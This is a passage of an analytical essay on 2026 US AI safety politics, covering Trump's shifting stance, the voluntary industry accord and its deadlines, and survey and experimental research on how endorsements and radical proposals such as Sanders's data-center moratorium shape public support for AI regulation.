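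Trump responded on September 14 with a series of posts that called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" against America and his own legacy, as Basu (2026) recounts in *I am the Hoax Buster*. He asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies, and he grouped fears about AI with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. That day he also phoned Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells most of the chips that AI developers use, while Huang was on stage at a conference run by the *All-In* podcast. *Trump calls Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang during summit* (Compton, 2026) reports that Trump told the audience through Huang's phone that the fears were a "hoax". Sacks and his co-hosts had suggested the previous week that the alarm was a coordinated operation tied to the election.

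The government was doing more than the president's words suggested. Senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). On the weekend after the "hoax" remark, Trump announced that he would appoint a new AI czar.

He was still resisting rules in public the following week. He told the United Nations that AI would be renamed "super intelligence", and his call to leave the technology "exactly where it is" made him sound less cautious than Chinese leader Xi Jinping, as Gold (2026) observed in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*.

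### The accord and what followed

On September 29, fifteen days after the "hoax" remark, Trump gathered the heads of the industry at the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The text does mention future "laws or regulations", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

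Both sides of the industry's argument found something to like in the accord. Amodei called it "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, and he seemed to consider the matter more settled than Amodei did. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding.

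The idea for the voluntary auditing pledge seems to have come from Zuckerberg. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traced it to a conversation involving him, and a source told her that he began thinking about it at the state dinner during Xi's visit to Washington the week before. If so, Zuckerberg proposed the pledge in September after having helped stop a voluntary testing order in May.

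On October 4 Trump announced a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office, as co-chair. Its recommendations are due within 120 days, by about the beginning of February 2027. Kupor told Curi that a fixed set of rules could soon be obsolete and have unintended effects. He thought outside audits that reported to company boards could be as powerful as ordinary regulation, because directors who ignored a bad report might be liable under securities law. That is plausible for a company with public shareholders, but such audits would do less to protect people who own no shares.

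Trump's remarks on AI regulation in November were mixed. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

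Meanwhile, officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, which is supposed to be independent, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This could mean the White House was taking safety testing more seriously, but it could also make it harder for the center to publish a result that embarrassed the president or a favored company.

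The accord got its first deadlines on December 3. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31. A company that misses a deadline breaks a promise to the president, who has many ways to make trouble for it but can also choose to overlook the lapse.

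### "Regulatory capture"

In November Amodei published a plan for binding rules, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, admit outside evaluators and submit to outside testing. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

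Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes a regulator that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Sacks has used it to argue that Anthropic exaggerates the danger to win rules that it can afford to follow but smaller rivals cannot. Vice President Vance's "Trojan horse" remark expresses a similar suspicion. The suspicion has precedents, since established firms in many industries have supported licensing that kept newcomers out.

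Amodei answered an earlier version of the charge in October 2025 by pointing out that Anthropic had backed a California law whose main requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up would not have to meet them. His new plan also targets frontier developers. Its waiting period of 60 to 90 days would hurt the leading companies most, including Anthropic, whose competitors could use the time to catch up.

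That reply works well for small companies, but less well for a newcomer that reaches the frontier with far fewer lawyers and safety staff than Anthropic has. Whether the plan protects the leading companies would depend on who does the evaluations, how quickly they decide and what they can refuse. Amodei's motives do not settle whether the rules would reduce the danger, because rules can do that and still benefit the company that proposes them.

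The accord that Sacks praised is open to the same objection. Its signatories helped shape their own obligations, and the chief executive of one of them apparently came up with the idea. If capture means companies writing their own rules, the accord fits that description better than a plan that would let the government stop their training runs.

### Which pressure worked?

Trump's position changed only a little, and his statements changed more than companies' obligations did. Between September 14 and December 3, he went from rejecting every guardrail except himself to setting dates for companies to hire auditors, but he did not accept a binding rule.

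The case for influence is strongest for the executives, but they wanted different things. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis helped make safety hard to ignore, and Trump first responded by attacking them. Zuckerberg offered something Trump could accept, a pledge that praised the industry and required no law. Basu summarized its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The public warnings may have created the need for a pledge, and Zuckerberg may have weakened it or made it possible in the first place. But the evidence for his role is thin, because the account of the dinner comes from one unnamed source.

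The Republican critics are harder to credit with influencing the White House. Basu's accounts of September mention Huang, Sacks and several of Sacks's friends, but not Hawley, Blackburn or Bannon. The critics may have mattered indirectly by reminding the White House that its own supporters were divided, but they had also done that in May and lost.

Security incidents did more to move the White House than any single critic. Officials started work on the testing order after Mythos appeared, and the July attack on Hugging Face gave them another reason to continue. Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The incidents also helped officials who were already in a position to act. Bessent could warn Wiles about the danger to banks, and Wiles could bring departments together. According to White House officials cited by TechCentral.ie,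 even Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos because they feared that China would get the models. By October, Curi counted Michael among the officials wary of new regulation. He may simply have wanted to keep American models away from China without slowing their development.

But the same incident can lead to different policies. Mythos led first to a 90-day testing plan and then, after three phone calls, to a weaker plan.

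Polls were bad for Trump throughout. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in mid-September, 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 17 percent of Trump's voters thought it "almost certain to happen". Sixty percent of the electorate thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. But public opinion alone cannot explain why Trump moved in late September, since Republican voters had already favored testing in May, when he dropped the order.

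The approaching election may have moved the White House. The midterms were five weeks away, and a signing ceremony with the country's best-known technology executives could help the president. The companies had their own reason to take part, because they were preparing for a Democratic Congress, as *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported. But if fear of voters had driven Trump, heavy losses should have pushed him further toward rules, and two weeks after the election he was telling foreign leaders that he opposed robust regulation. He may have concluded that voters cared more about other things, or that he would not face them again.

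Of the possible influences on the White House, the talks with China are the most uncertain. Bessent met his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, on September 20, and Xi came to Washington later that week. Journalists expected AI safety to be a central subject, and Altman and Huang were due at the state dinner. If Trump wanted promises from Xi, he had some reason to obtain promises from American companies too. But no public document connects the accord to anything Xi said, and Trump usually cited China as a reason to avoid rules.

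Sanders had asked for such talks. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, which his office released in May, he welcomed the news that Trump and Xi would discuss AI risks and urged them to work toward a treaty banning superintelligence. He mentioned that he had recently brought American and Chinese scientists to the Capitol, but he did not claim to have caused the talks, and there is no sign that he did.

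The record suggests that security incidents gave officials a reason to act, Bessent and Wiles kept the subject on the agenda, and people who could reach Trump directly kept the resulting measures voluntary. It does not establish how much each contributed to the accord, or whether Trump was mainly thinking about the election. Any arrangement that depends on personal access can end quickly. Wiles ran White House AI policy for eight months, and her departure left what The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* called a void.

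### Pope Leo's encyclical

Pope Leo XIV has an audience that neither Sacks nor Sanders can match, including many of Trump's supporters. He chose his name partly to honor Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching), *Rerum Novarum*, dealt with the treatment of workers during the industrial revolution. He said AI raised similar questions about labor and human dignity. His own encyclical on AI made it a religious issue for Catholic politicians. It also reached receptive conservatives. Kahn noted that many religious Christians regard AI as a kind of "false god".

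There is little evidence that the pope's encyclical changed any politician's position. Ro Khanna made the clearest use of it in August, when he cited the pope's teaching instead of saying whether he supported a halt. He had criticized the industry before, so the encyclical gave him a respected authority to cite and a way to avoid the question. JD Vance, the most powerful Catholic in the Trump administration, was still warning in the fall that heavy regulation could help China. Bannon, also a Catholic, was already demanding that the government approve powerful models before their release.

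## Do endorsements change what voters think?

Pope Leo may have influenced few politicians, but well-known backers can also try to reach Congress through voters. Most voters already agree with much of what AI safety advocates want, so an endorsement can't win them over on those points, but it can give some of them a reason to associate those ideas with the other party.

### Where opinion stands

In late September 2026, about two weeks after Trump called fears about AI a hoax, 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Among Democrats, 76 percent thought it was developing too fast, as did 54 percent of Republicans. In the mid-September poll, a similar share of respondents, 63 percent, saw at least a moderate risk to human survival.

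Support for specific rules is even higher. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) of 1,690 adults, 89 percent wanted companies to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems. The same share wanted independent reviews before release, and 81 percent would let the federal government block a system that posed a risk. Republicans were only two to four points behind Democrats on each question, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

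Those figures probably overstate how firmly people hold these views. The questions included no downsides, such as higher prices or a smaller lead over China. The answers also add up to about 100 percent without any "not sure" category, so people with no opinion apparently had to pick a side.

For its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), the advocacy group AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked likely voters to choose between two approaches at a time. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8, and to a ban on more powerful AI by 66 to 21. When the choice was between the ban and no regulation, they preferred the ban by 63 to 17. The senator in the earlier bargaining example chose in much the same way.

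How much an endorsement can raise support therefore depends on the policy. If 89 percent of people support disclosure, an endorsement can add at most 11 points and could lose many more. Support for a ban, which 21 percent choose over mandatory standards, has much more room to grow. Sanders has endorsed the ban, the position that most needs new supporters and has the least public support to lose if an endorsement backfires.

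Voters also don't yet connect AI with one party. AP-NORC found that 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, 22 percent of Democrats and 22 percent of Republicans answered "about the same" on AI regulation. Cross-party agreement was far lower on other issues. A politician who makes AI safety a personal cause could lead voters to connect AI with that politician's party.

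### How a politician's position becomes a voter's opinion

The political scientist John Zaller gave the best-known account of elite cues in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people form their answers when a pollster asks, rather than holding ready-made opinions. They draw on whichever messages come to mind from those they have accepted from politicians and the media. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they are also better at recognizing and rejecting those from the other side.

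In Zaller's model, when leaders of both parties send the same message, the most attentive voters agree with it most, because they have heard it most often. When the leaders disagree, these voters divide most sharply. On AI testing, the parties have been closer to agreement than to conflict, with Hawley and Blumenthal sponsoring a bill together. A prominent Democrat's endorsement could push them toward conflict, particularly if Trump responded by attacking the idea.

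Gabriel Lenz, another political scientist, studied whether voters choose politicians who share their opinions or adopt the opinions of politicians they already support. If Sanders's admirers support a ban on superintelligence, for example, they may have adopted his view, or they may admire him partly because he holds it. For *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Lenz used surveys of the same people before and after an issue became prominent, such as George W. Bush's proposal in the 2000 campaign to let workers invest some of their Social Security taxes. People seldom switched candidates over an issue like this. More often they adopted the position of the candidate they already supported.

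Lenz's finding should encourage a backer with many loyal followers, but it is less useful for winning over people who are loyal to someone else. It also doesn't show whether voters are swayed by the politician or by the argument, since politicians usually give reasons for their positions. People who watched Jimmy Carter debate Gerald Ford in 1976 tended to adopt their preferred candidate's position on unemployment insurance, but they had also heard his reasons. To separate the two effects, researchers have to control whether people hear the endorsement, the argument, or both.

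### Experiments with politicians' names

*The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (Broockman and Butler, 2017) reports an experiment in which eight Democratic state legislators in the Midwest let researchers randomize the official letters they sent to constituents. The researchers first surveyed voters on four issues where each legislator's position was likely to be unpopular locally. They chose some voters at random to receive a letter in which the legislator took a position the voter did not already share. About a week later, they asked for the voters' views again in a telephone survey that seemed unrelated.

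WashU's *Politicians have power to change voters’ minds, study shows* (2014) reports that voters who received a letter explaining a legislator's disagreement with them were about five percent more likely to adopt the legislator's view. The first experiment involved one legislator and 1,146 voters, of whom 395 completed the second survey. The second added seven legislators and varied how thoroughly the letters justified their positions. Long justifications worked no better than short ones. Voters did not think less of a legislator who disagreed with them.

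A change of that size from one letter is respectable, but nobody knows how long it lasted, and the people who answered the second survey were somewhat older than those who didn't. Leicht thought some lawmakers were hiding their views on AI until after the midterms. For them, it may matter less that the letters persuaded voters than that voters didn't punish the legislators who sent them, which suggests that lawmakers could take a position without losing many voters. But nobody was running advertisements against the eight legislators over their letters, as an AI super PAC might do.

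State legislators are often little known even in their own districts, but *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2018) tested the influence of Donald Trump, one of the most famous politicians in the world. Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on several issues, so the researchers could truthfully attribute either to him. They surveyed 1,300 Americans, randomly divided into three groups. One group learned of Trump's liberal statements, another of his conservative ones, and the third answered without hearing his name. According to BYU's *Does political party trump ideology?*, one question told people that Trump supported a minimum wage above $10 an hour and asked whether they did too.

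Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to follow him, whether he took a liberal or a conservative position. If that still holds, Trump could probably win over many Republicans to AI licensing by supporting it, even though conservatives usually dislike that kind of regulation. Sanders does not have comparable influence over Republicans.

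A follow-up, *Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking?*, found that people who cared a great deal about an issue resisted partisan cues that went against their ideology, but more readily followed cues that agreed with it. Trump might therefore struggle to reassure a parent who already worries about chatbots.

Stephen Nicholson's "Polarizing Cues" (2012) is the most discouraging study for famous partisans who want to win support for a policy. He ran survey experiments during the 2008 presidential election in which some people learned that Barack Obama or John McCain supported a policy. These endorsements did not persuade members of the politician's own party, but they made members of the other party less supportive of the policy. In an experiment with George W. Bush's name, Democrats likewise became less supportive and Republicans did not change their views. Politicians' names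 also put people off more than party labels did.

Nicholson disagrees with Barber and Pope about whether leaders change the views of their own supporters. This may be because the liberal Trump positions in Barber and Pope's study were news to many Republicans, while few people in 2008 would have been surprised by what Obama and McCain supported in Nicholson's. Sanders's views on AI companies would also surprise few people, so his endorsement may be more like those in Nicholson's study.

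Cues also look weaker in settings that resemble ordinary life. Skytte's *The Effect of Real-News Party Cues* used 70 real news articles about policy proposals, each shown with or without the parties' positions, and found that the cues had mostly modest effects among 12,177 Americans. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (2026) reports that people rely less on party cues when they know more about the policy, while thinking harder makes no difference. Advocates who worry about a divisive sponsor might therefore benefit from explaining the bill in detail. Superintelligence is harder to explain this way, because few voters know much about it and experts disagree about what the word covers.

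### Sanders's name on an AI bill

Verasight has run the closest available test of how Bernie Sanders's backing affects support for an AI policy. In a June 2026 survey, it described a bill that would make AI companies transfer 50 percent of their stock to a publicly owned fund. It told 841 randomly assigned respondents that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed the bill and told 849 others only that "a Senator" had. The questions were otherwise identical. Support was 64 percent with his name and 69 percent without it.

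The gap of five points could be partly or entirely chance. For two groups of this size, the usual 95 percent margin of error on the difference is:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 841 + 0.69 × 0.31 ÷ 849) ≈ 4.5 points

Verasight weighted its answers to match the population, which raises the margin of error to a little over five points. So Sanders's name could plausibly have lowered overall support by anywhere from about zero to ten points, and a substantial gain is unlikely.

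The drop in support was larger among Republicans. Verasight reported that 59 percent of them supported the proposal when it came from an unnamed senator and 48 percent when it came from Sanders. If roughly 250 Republicans saw each version, the margin of error on that difference would be about ten points, so the 11-point drop is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

Verasight's article gives no figure for Democrats who saw Sanders's name, but the totals limit how much he could have helped. If Republicans made up between a third and 45 percent of each group, their 11-point drop would account for 3.7 to 5 points of the 5-point overall decline. Support among everyone else, taken together, would then have stayed about the same or fallen slightly. Since 82 percent of Democrats supported the bill when no name was attached, Sanders had few of them left to persuade.

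This fits Nicholson's pattern, but one result is a reason for caution about the smaller groups. When the question named Sanders, support fell from 81 to 69 percent among people aged 18 to 29, who might be expected to like him, but did not change among those aged 30 to 49. This has no obvious explanation and may just be noise.

The proposal is also a poor proxy for a safety rule. Taking half of a company's stock resembles what Sanders has advocated throughout his career, so his name may have reminded Republicans of socialism in a way that it would not for an audit law. On the other hand, some people in the group that wasn't told who sponsored the bill probably already knew it was his, so the comparison may understate the effect of his name. Nearly half of Republicans still supported the bill when they knew it was his.

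No published experiment appears to have tested whether attaching Sanders's name to a disclosure law, a pause or a ban on superintelligence changes support for it, or whether attaching Trump's name to an AI policy does. In May 2026, the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) found that 77 percent of 750 Republican voters supported the plan for government testing that Trump was said to be considering. But every participant heard Trump's name, so the poll can't show whether it affected their support.

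A rough comparison suggests that mentioning Trump did not add much support. Excluding the roughly 11 percent of ARI's participants who took neither side, 86 percent supported testing. A month later, 87 percent of Republicans favored independent reviews in a Verasight poll that did not mention Trump and apparently offered no "not sure" option. The questions and samples differ, and we cannot tell from either figure what would happen if Trump campaigned against testing.

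### What a divisive endorsement does to 65 percent support

Even a small average effect can hide movements in opposite directions. As an example, imagine an electorate that is 45 percent Democrats, 45 percent Republicans and 10 percent independents, and an AI rule that 65 percent of voters support. The rule has the support of 75 percent of Democrats, 55 percent of Republicans and 65 percent of independents. A famous Democrat then endorses it. The change in total support is:

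change = 0.45 × Democrats' gain − 0.45 × Republicans' loss

Suppose support falls by 11 points among Republicans, as it did in response to Sanders's name in the Verasight experiment, rises by 5 points among Democrats, and doesn't change among independents. The 5 comes from the legislators' letters and is treated here as percentage points. Total support then falls by 2.7 points (0.45 × 5 − 0.45 × 11 = −2.7), to about 62 percent.

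| Response to the endorsement | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | All voters in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No endorsement | 75% | 55% | 65% |
| Democrats +5, Republicans −5 | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Democrats +5, Republicans −11 | 80% | 44% | 62% |
| Democrats unchanged, Republicans −11 | 75% | 44% | 60% |

A national poll would still find a comfortable majority for the rule in every case, but in the last two, most Republicans no longer support it. That seriously hurts a bill that needs Republican votes in the Senate, because those senators have to win Republican primaries. In the second case, the average stays the same, but the gap between the parties grows from 20 points to 30.

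The result would be different for a Republican endorser. If Hawley raised Republican support by 5 points, to 60 percent, without losing any Democrats, total support would rise to about 67 percent. Nobody has measured his effect, and Democrats might dislike his name as much as Republicans dislike Sanders's. But even if total support stayed the same, he would add supporters in the party whose senators the bill needs.

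The example leaves out the attention an endorser can bring to a bill. An endorser who lowers support by two or three points but gets the bill onto the news might still improve its chances, particularly if most people had never heard of it. The example also assumes that voters hear from only one endorser. Sanders and Bannon both oppose data centers, and a Republican who hears from both may not treat the issue as a Democratic one.

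### Is AI already becoming a partisan issue?

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They were puzzled that AI had not become strongly polarizing even though people expect it to transform the labor market. This may be partly because politicians had not yet chosen sides. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which combines a survey of state legislators with case studies, found broad early support for regulation in both parties, even for the more controversial kinds, partly because there were no established party cues or settled coalitions.

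Other evidence suggests that this period is ending. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey by Sophie Borwein and four colleagues, who asked about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada who would gain and lose from AI. People who saw AI as a threat favored policies to delay or stop job losses, while optimists preferred helping workers adapt, and these beliefs already lined up with party preferences. In a May 2026 Harris poll reported by Axios (2026), 44 percent of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 35 percent of Democrats. Axios suggested that Trump's enthusiasm may have reassured Republicans. That is plausible, but Democrats also tend to be younger and more worried about entry-level jobs, which could also help explain the gap.

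Opinions also depend on who would do the regulating. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reported that by February 2026 Democrats had become more skeptical than Republicans that the U.S. government could regulate AI effectively, reversing the earlier pattern. The obvious reason is that Trump was president. A Democratic president in 2029 might reverse the pattern again and make Republican voters warier of a federal license than they are today.

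These findings are easier to reconcile if safety testing and AI in general are separate questions. The parties agree about keeping AI under human control, but AP-NORC found that they disagree about how much weight the government should give to environmental harm and competition with other countries. An endorser who combines all of these in one bill, as Sanders did in March, attaches issues that divide voters to one on which they agree.

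### Scientists, executives and the pope

Backers without a party might avoid the problem. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, published in January 2026 by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that opposes preemption. Respondents saw statements about AI by five prominent men, who were not named. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo that AI's builders must "cultivate moral discernment", and 44 percent agreed with Hawley that AI was working against "the working man". Thirty-eight percent agreed with Sam Altman's hopes for scientific progress, and 35 percent with David Sacks's call to cut red tape. Only 32 percent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation, and nearly as many disagreed.

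Since nobody saw the names, this tested only the messages. It shows that Hawley's criticism of AI appeals to more people than Sacks's enthusiasm does, but it doesn't show whether either man's endorsement would help. The pope's statement is easy to agree with because it asks for good intentions and doesn't specify a law. To measure the effect of his name, the researchers would have needed a second group that knew who was speaking.

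Surveys about trust give an indirect answer. The Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) found that adults trusted researchers at universities and nonprofits, and independent technology journalists, among others, for guidance on AI safety. One in five trusted nobody. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. People viewed AI scientists most negatively, largely because they doubted their prudence, but views of AI scientists were less politicized than views of the other two groups.

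AI scientists may therefore be a safer choice than Sanders for reaching Republicans, even though their reputation is weaker. People may also doubt the prudence of someone like Hinton less, since he left Google to warn about the technology he had helped create. That is a guess, because a survey about AI scientists as a group can't show how people respond to one of them.

In the Verasight survey, 43 percent of respondents thought AI companies designed their proposals for regulation mainly to benefit themselves, and only 9 percent thought they mainly wanted to protect the public. Yet most voters in September thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. These views are consistent, because voters may accept Amodei's account of the danger and still suspect that his solution would suit Anthropic, which is roughly what Sacks wants them to think.

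### What Oprah Winfrey did for Obama

The best-known estimate of a celebrity's political influence is for Oprah Winfrey's endorsement of Barack Obama before the 2008 Democratic primaries, when she was the country's most popular talk-show host. In "Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?", the economists Craig Garthwaite and Timothy Moore compared places where she had more followers with those where she had fewer, based on subscriptions to her magazine and sales of the books she recommended.

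Obama did better and turnout was higher where Winfrey was more popular. Her popularity did not predict how he had done in his earlier elections, so the result probably doesn't just reflect existing support for him. Garthwaite and Moore estimated that her endorsement brought him about one million additional votes, with a range of roughly 420,000 to 1.6 million.

Winfrey had several advantages that a celebrity who signs an AI statement lacks. She was choosing between candidates of the same party who agreed on most issues, so her fans didn't have to change their principles or support the other side. They could also act on her advice simply by voting for Obama. Someone who admires Prince Harry and learns that he wants to prohibit superintelligence has no equivalent choice on the ballot. Very few people have had an audience as large and loyal as Winfrey's.

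### The open statements of 2023 and 2025

Most of the famous names in AI safety signed at least one of three public statements. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's most prominent researchers, along with Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No such pause followed, and Musk launched xAI the same year.

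The Center for AI Safety followed in May with a one-sentence statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. It included no policy proposal, which made it easier to sign. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of the leading companies, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei.

The October 2025 statement went further than either of these, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and strong public support for building it. Its signatories also included Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser. In Zaller's terms, a list like this signals to voters that the question has not become a party matter. It avoids the weakness of a bill with one famous sponsor, although a voter who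 reads only that Prince Harry signed won't get that signal.

Americans became more concerned about AI around the time of the 2023 statements. In Pew's surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, then stayed at about half for the next two years. But ChatGPT came out just before the first survey and GPT-4 a few months later, so millions of people were trying the technology and reading about it during the same period. The signatories may have helped people interpret what they were seeing, though two national surveys can't show how much of the 14-point rise they caused.

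Any effect of the 2025 statement is even harder to detect. By January 2026, 71 percent of the voters Toscano and Stone surveyed saw AI as concerning or a big threat, but Toscano and Stone had not asked the same question just before the statement. Later polls came after the release of Mythos, the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, which could also have changed voters' views. A useful test would have shown some people the statement with the signatories' names and others the statement without them.

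### Warnings without a famous name

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three experiments on how warnings about existential risk affect readers, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits.

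Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried them more to begin with. That weakens a common complaint on the left that talk of extinction distracts the public from what AI is doing now. So Sanders can probably talk about superintelligence without making his followers less concerned about jobs.

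Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that a few headlines can raise the concern people report soon afterward, even without a celebrity. But they did not compare endorsers, so we can't tell from their results whether Hinton would have been more convincing than Sanders or an unnamed expert. People who are concerned about a risk may also not support a pause, and they may forget a headline within days.

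Messages can weaken support for rules too. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment in which a representative sample of 2,142 Americans received either positive or negative information about AI's environmental effects. The positive information made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more willing to subsidize AI adoption. Voters' agreement on AI rules may therefore be less secure than the polls suggest, because AI companies have barely begun to argue their side to voters.

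## Do radical proposals help moderate ones? The data-center moratorium

A strict proposal can be unpopular and still make people more willing to accept a milder one. Supporters of Sanders's bills hope for this effect. A senator who would never vote to ban superintelligence might come to see independent audits as a reasonable compromise. The proposed ban is too recent to show whether this works. Sanders's call for a data-center moratorium is a better test, because he made it a year ago and politicians in both parties have since taken up versions of the idea.

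### How radicals can help or hurt moderates

Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the help or harm that a movement's radicals bring to its moderates. Haines, in *Radical Flank Effects*, explains that a group counts as radical or moderate depending on how legitimate its aims, language and tactics seem to outsiders. Radicals help if outsiders compare the two groups and decide the moderates are reasonable, or if opponents make a deal with the moderates to avoid facing the radicals. They hurt if outsiders judge the whole movement by its most extreme members.

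Herbert Haines made the first systematic study of the effect in the 1980s, using the American civil rights movement. In a 1988 book, he ranked seven organizations from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee and tracked each one's income from outside supporters between 1952 and 1970. The moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957 on, while that of the two most radical groups fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had driven white supporters toward the moderates. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) recommended the book but noted that 46 percent of the income figures were estimates or missing. Donors may also have been responding to what the moderates had achieved.

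Haines made a similar argument about Congress, which passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis. Both laws met old demands of the moderate groups, so he inferred that officials who had to choose between radical and moderate demands chose the moderate ones. Sanders's supporters hope for something close to this. But the Black Panthers, one of the groups Haines credited with frightening officials, were founded in 1966, after both laws had passed.

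Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments to test how an activist group's demands and tactics affect public support for a more moderate group. In the animal rights experiment, 1,116 people read about an activist group and then about a moderate one, which was described the same way to everyone. Depending on the version, the activist group wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to eating animals. Its members either marched peacefully or blocked offices, poured blood on delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence. The climate experiment, with 1,656 people, followed the same design. The activists wanted to end fossil fuel use either within a year or, for cars and heating, over 15 years. They either marched or damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars.

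Radical tactics by the activists raised support for the moderate animal rights group from 5.01 to 5.25 on a 7-point scale, and for the moderate climate group from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale. Both are small gains of about 0.14 standard deviations. Radical aims had no detectable effect on support for the moderates in either experiment, and in the climate experiment support changed by about half a point.

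That is discouraging for Sanders, who has pursued radical aims through conventional tactics, introducing bills in the Senate and holding press conferences. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public pays more attention to what activists do than to what they say they want. A bill might get more attention than a mission statement because it can become law, but their experiments didn't test that.

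The experiments also made it easy for the moderates to benefit. Participants read about both groups within minutes of each other, and no opponent tried to convince them that the groups were really the same. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a larger experiment, with a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, in which a moderate climate group gained nothing from extreme protests. The protests also lowered support for climate policies such as a tax on fossil fuel companies.

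So radicals don't always help moderates. The most important condition, which Leicht names, is that a moderate group must share the radicals' broad goal but propose softer means, since otherwise nobody is there to benefit. Outsiders must also be able to tell the two groups apart. *Strength in Weakness* adds that weak radical groups help more than strong ones, which are more likely to damage the movement's credibility and provoke a backlash. By that reasoning, Sanders's lack of votes could help moderates. But companies have less reason to bargain over a bill they don't expect to pass.

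### What the March bill would do

Under the U.S. Senate text of the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, a site of any size counts as an AI data center if anyone uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts, roughly the average use of 16,000 American homes, and has either liquid cooling or the equipment to deliver 20 kilowatts to a single rack of computers. The 20-megawatt threshold therefore brings in large sites that could run AI, even if their owners say they won't, and doesn't exempt smaller sites that run AI at scale.

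Companies could neither build new AI data centers nor upgrade existing ones until Congress passed laws that met three sets of conditions:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to make sure that they are safe and do not threaten "the future of humanity", among other things.
- Workers share in the gains from AI, through policies that prevent job losses and spread the companies' wealth.
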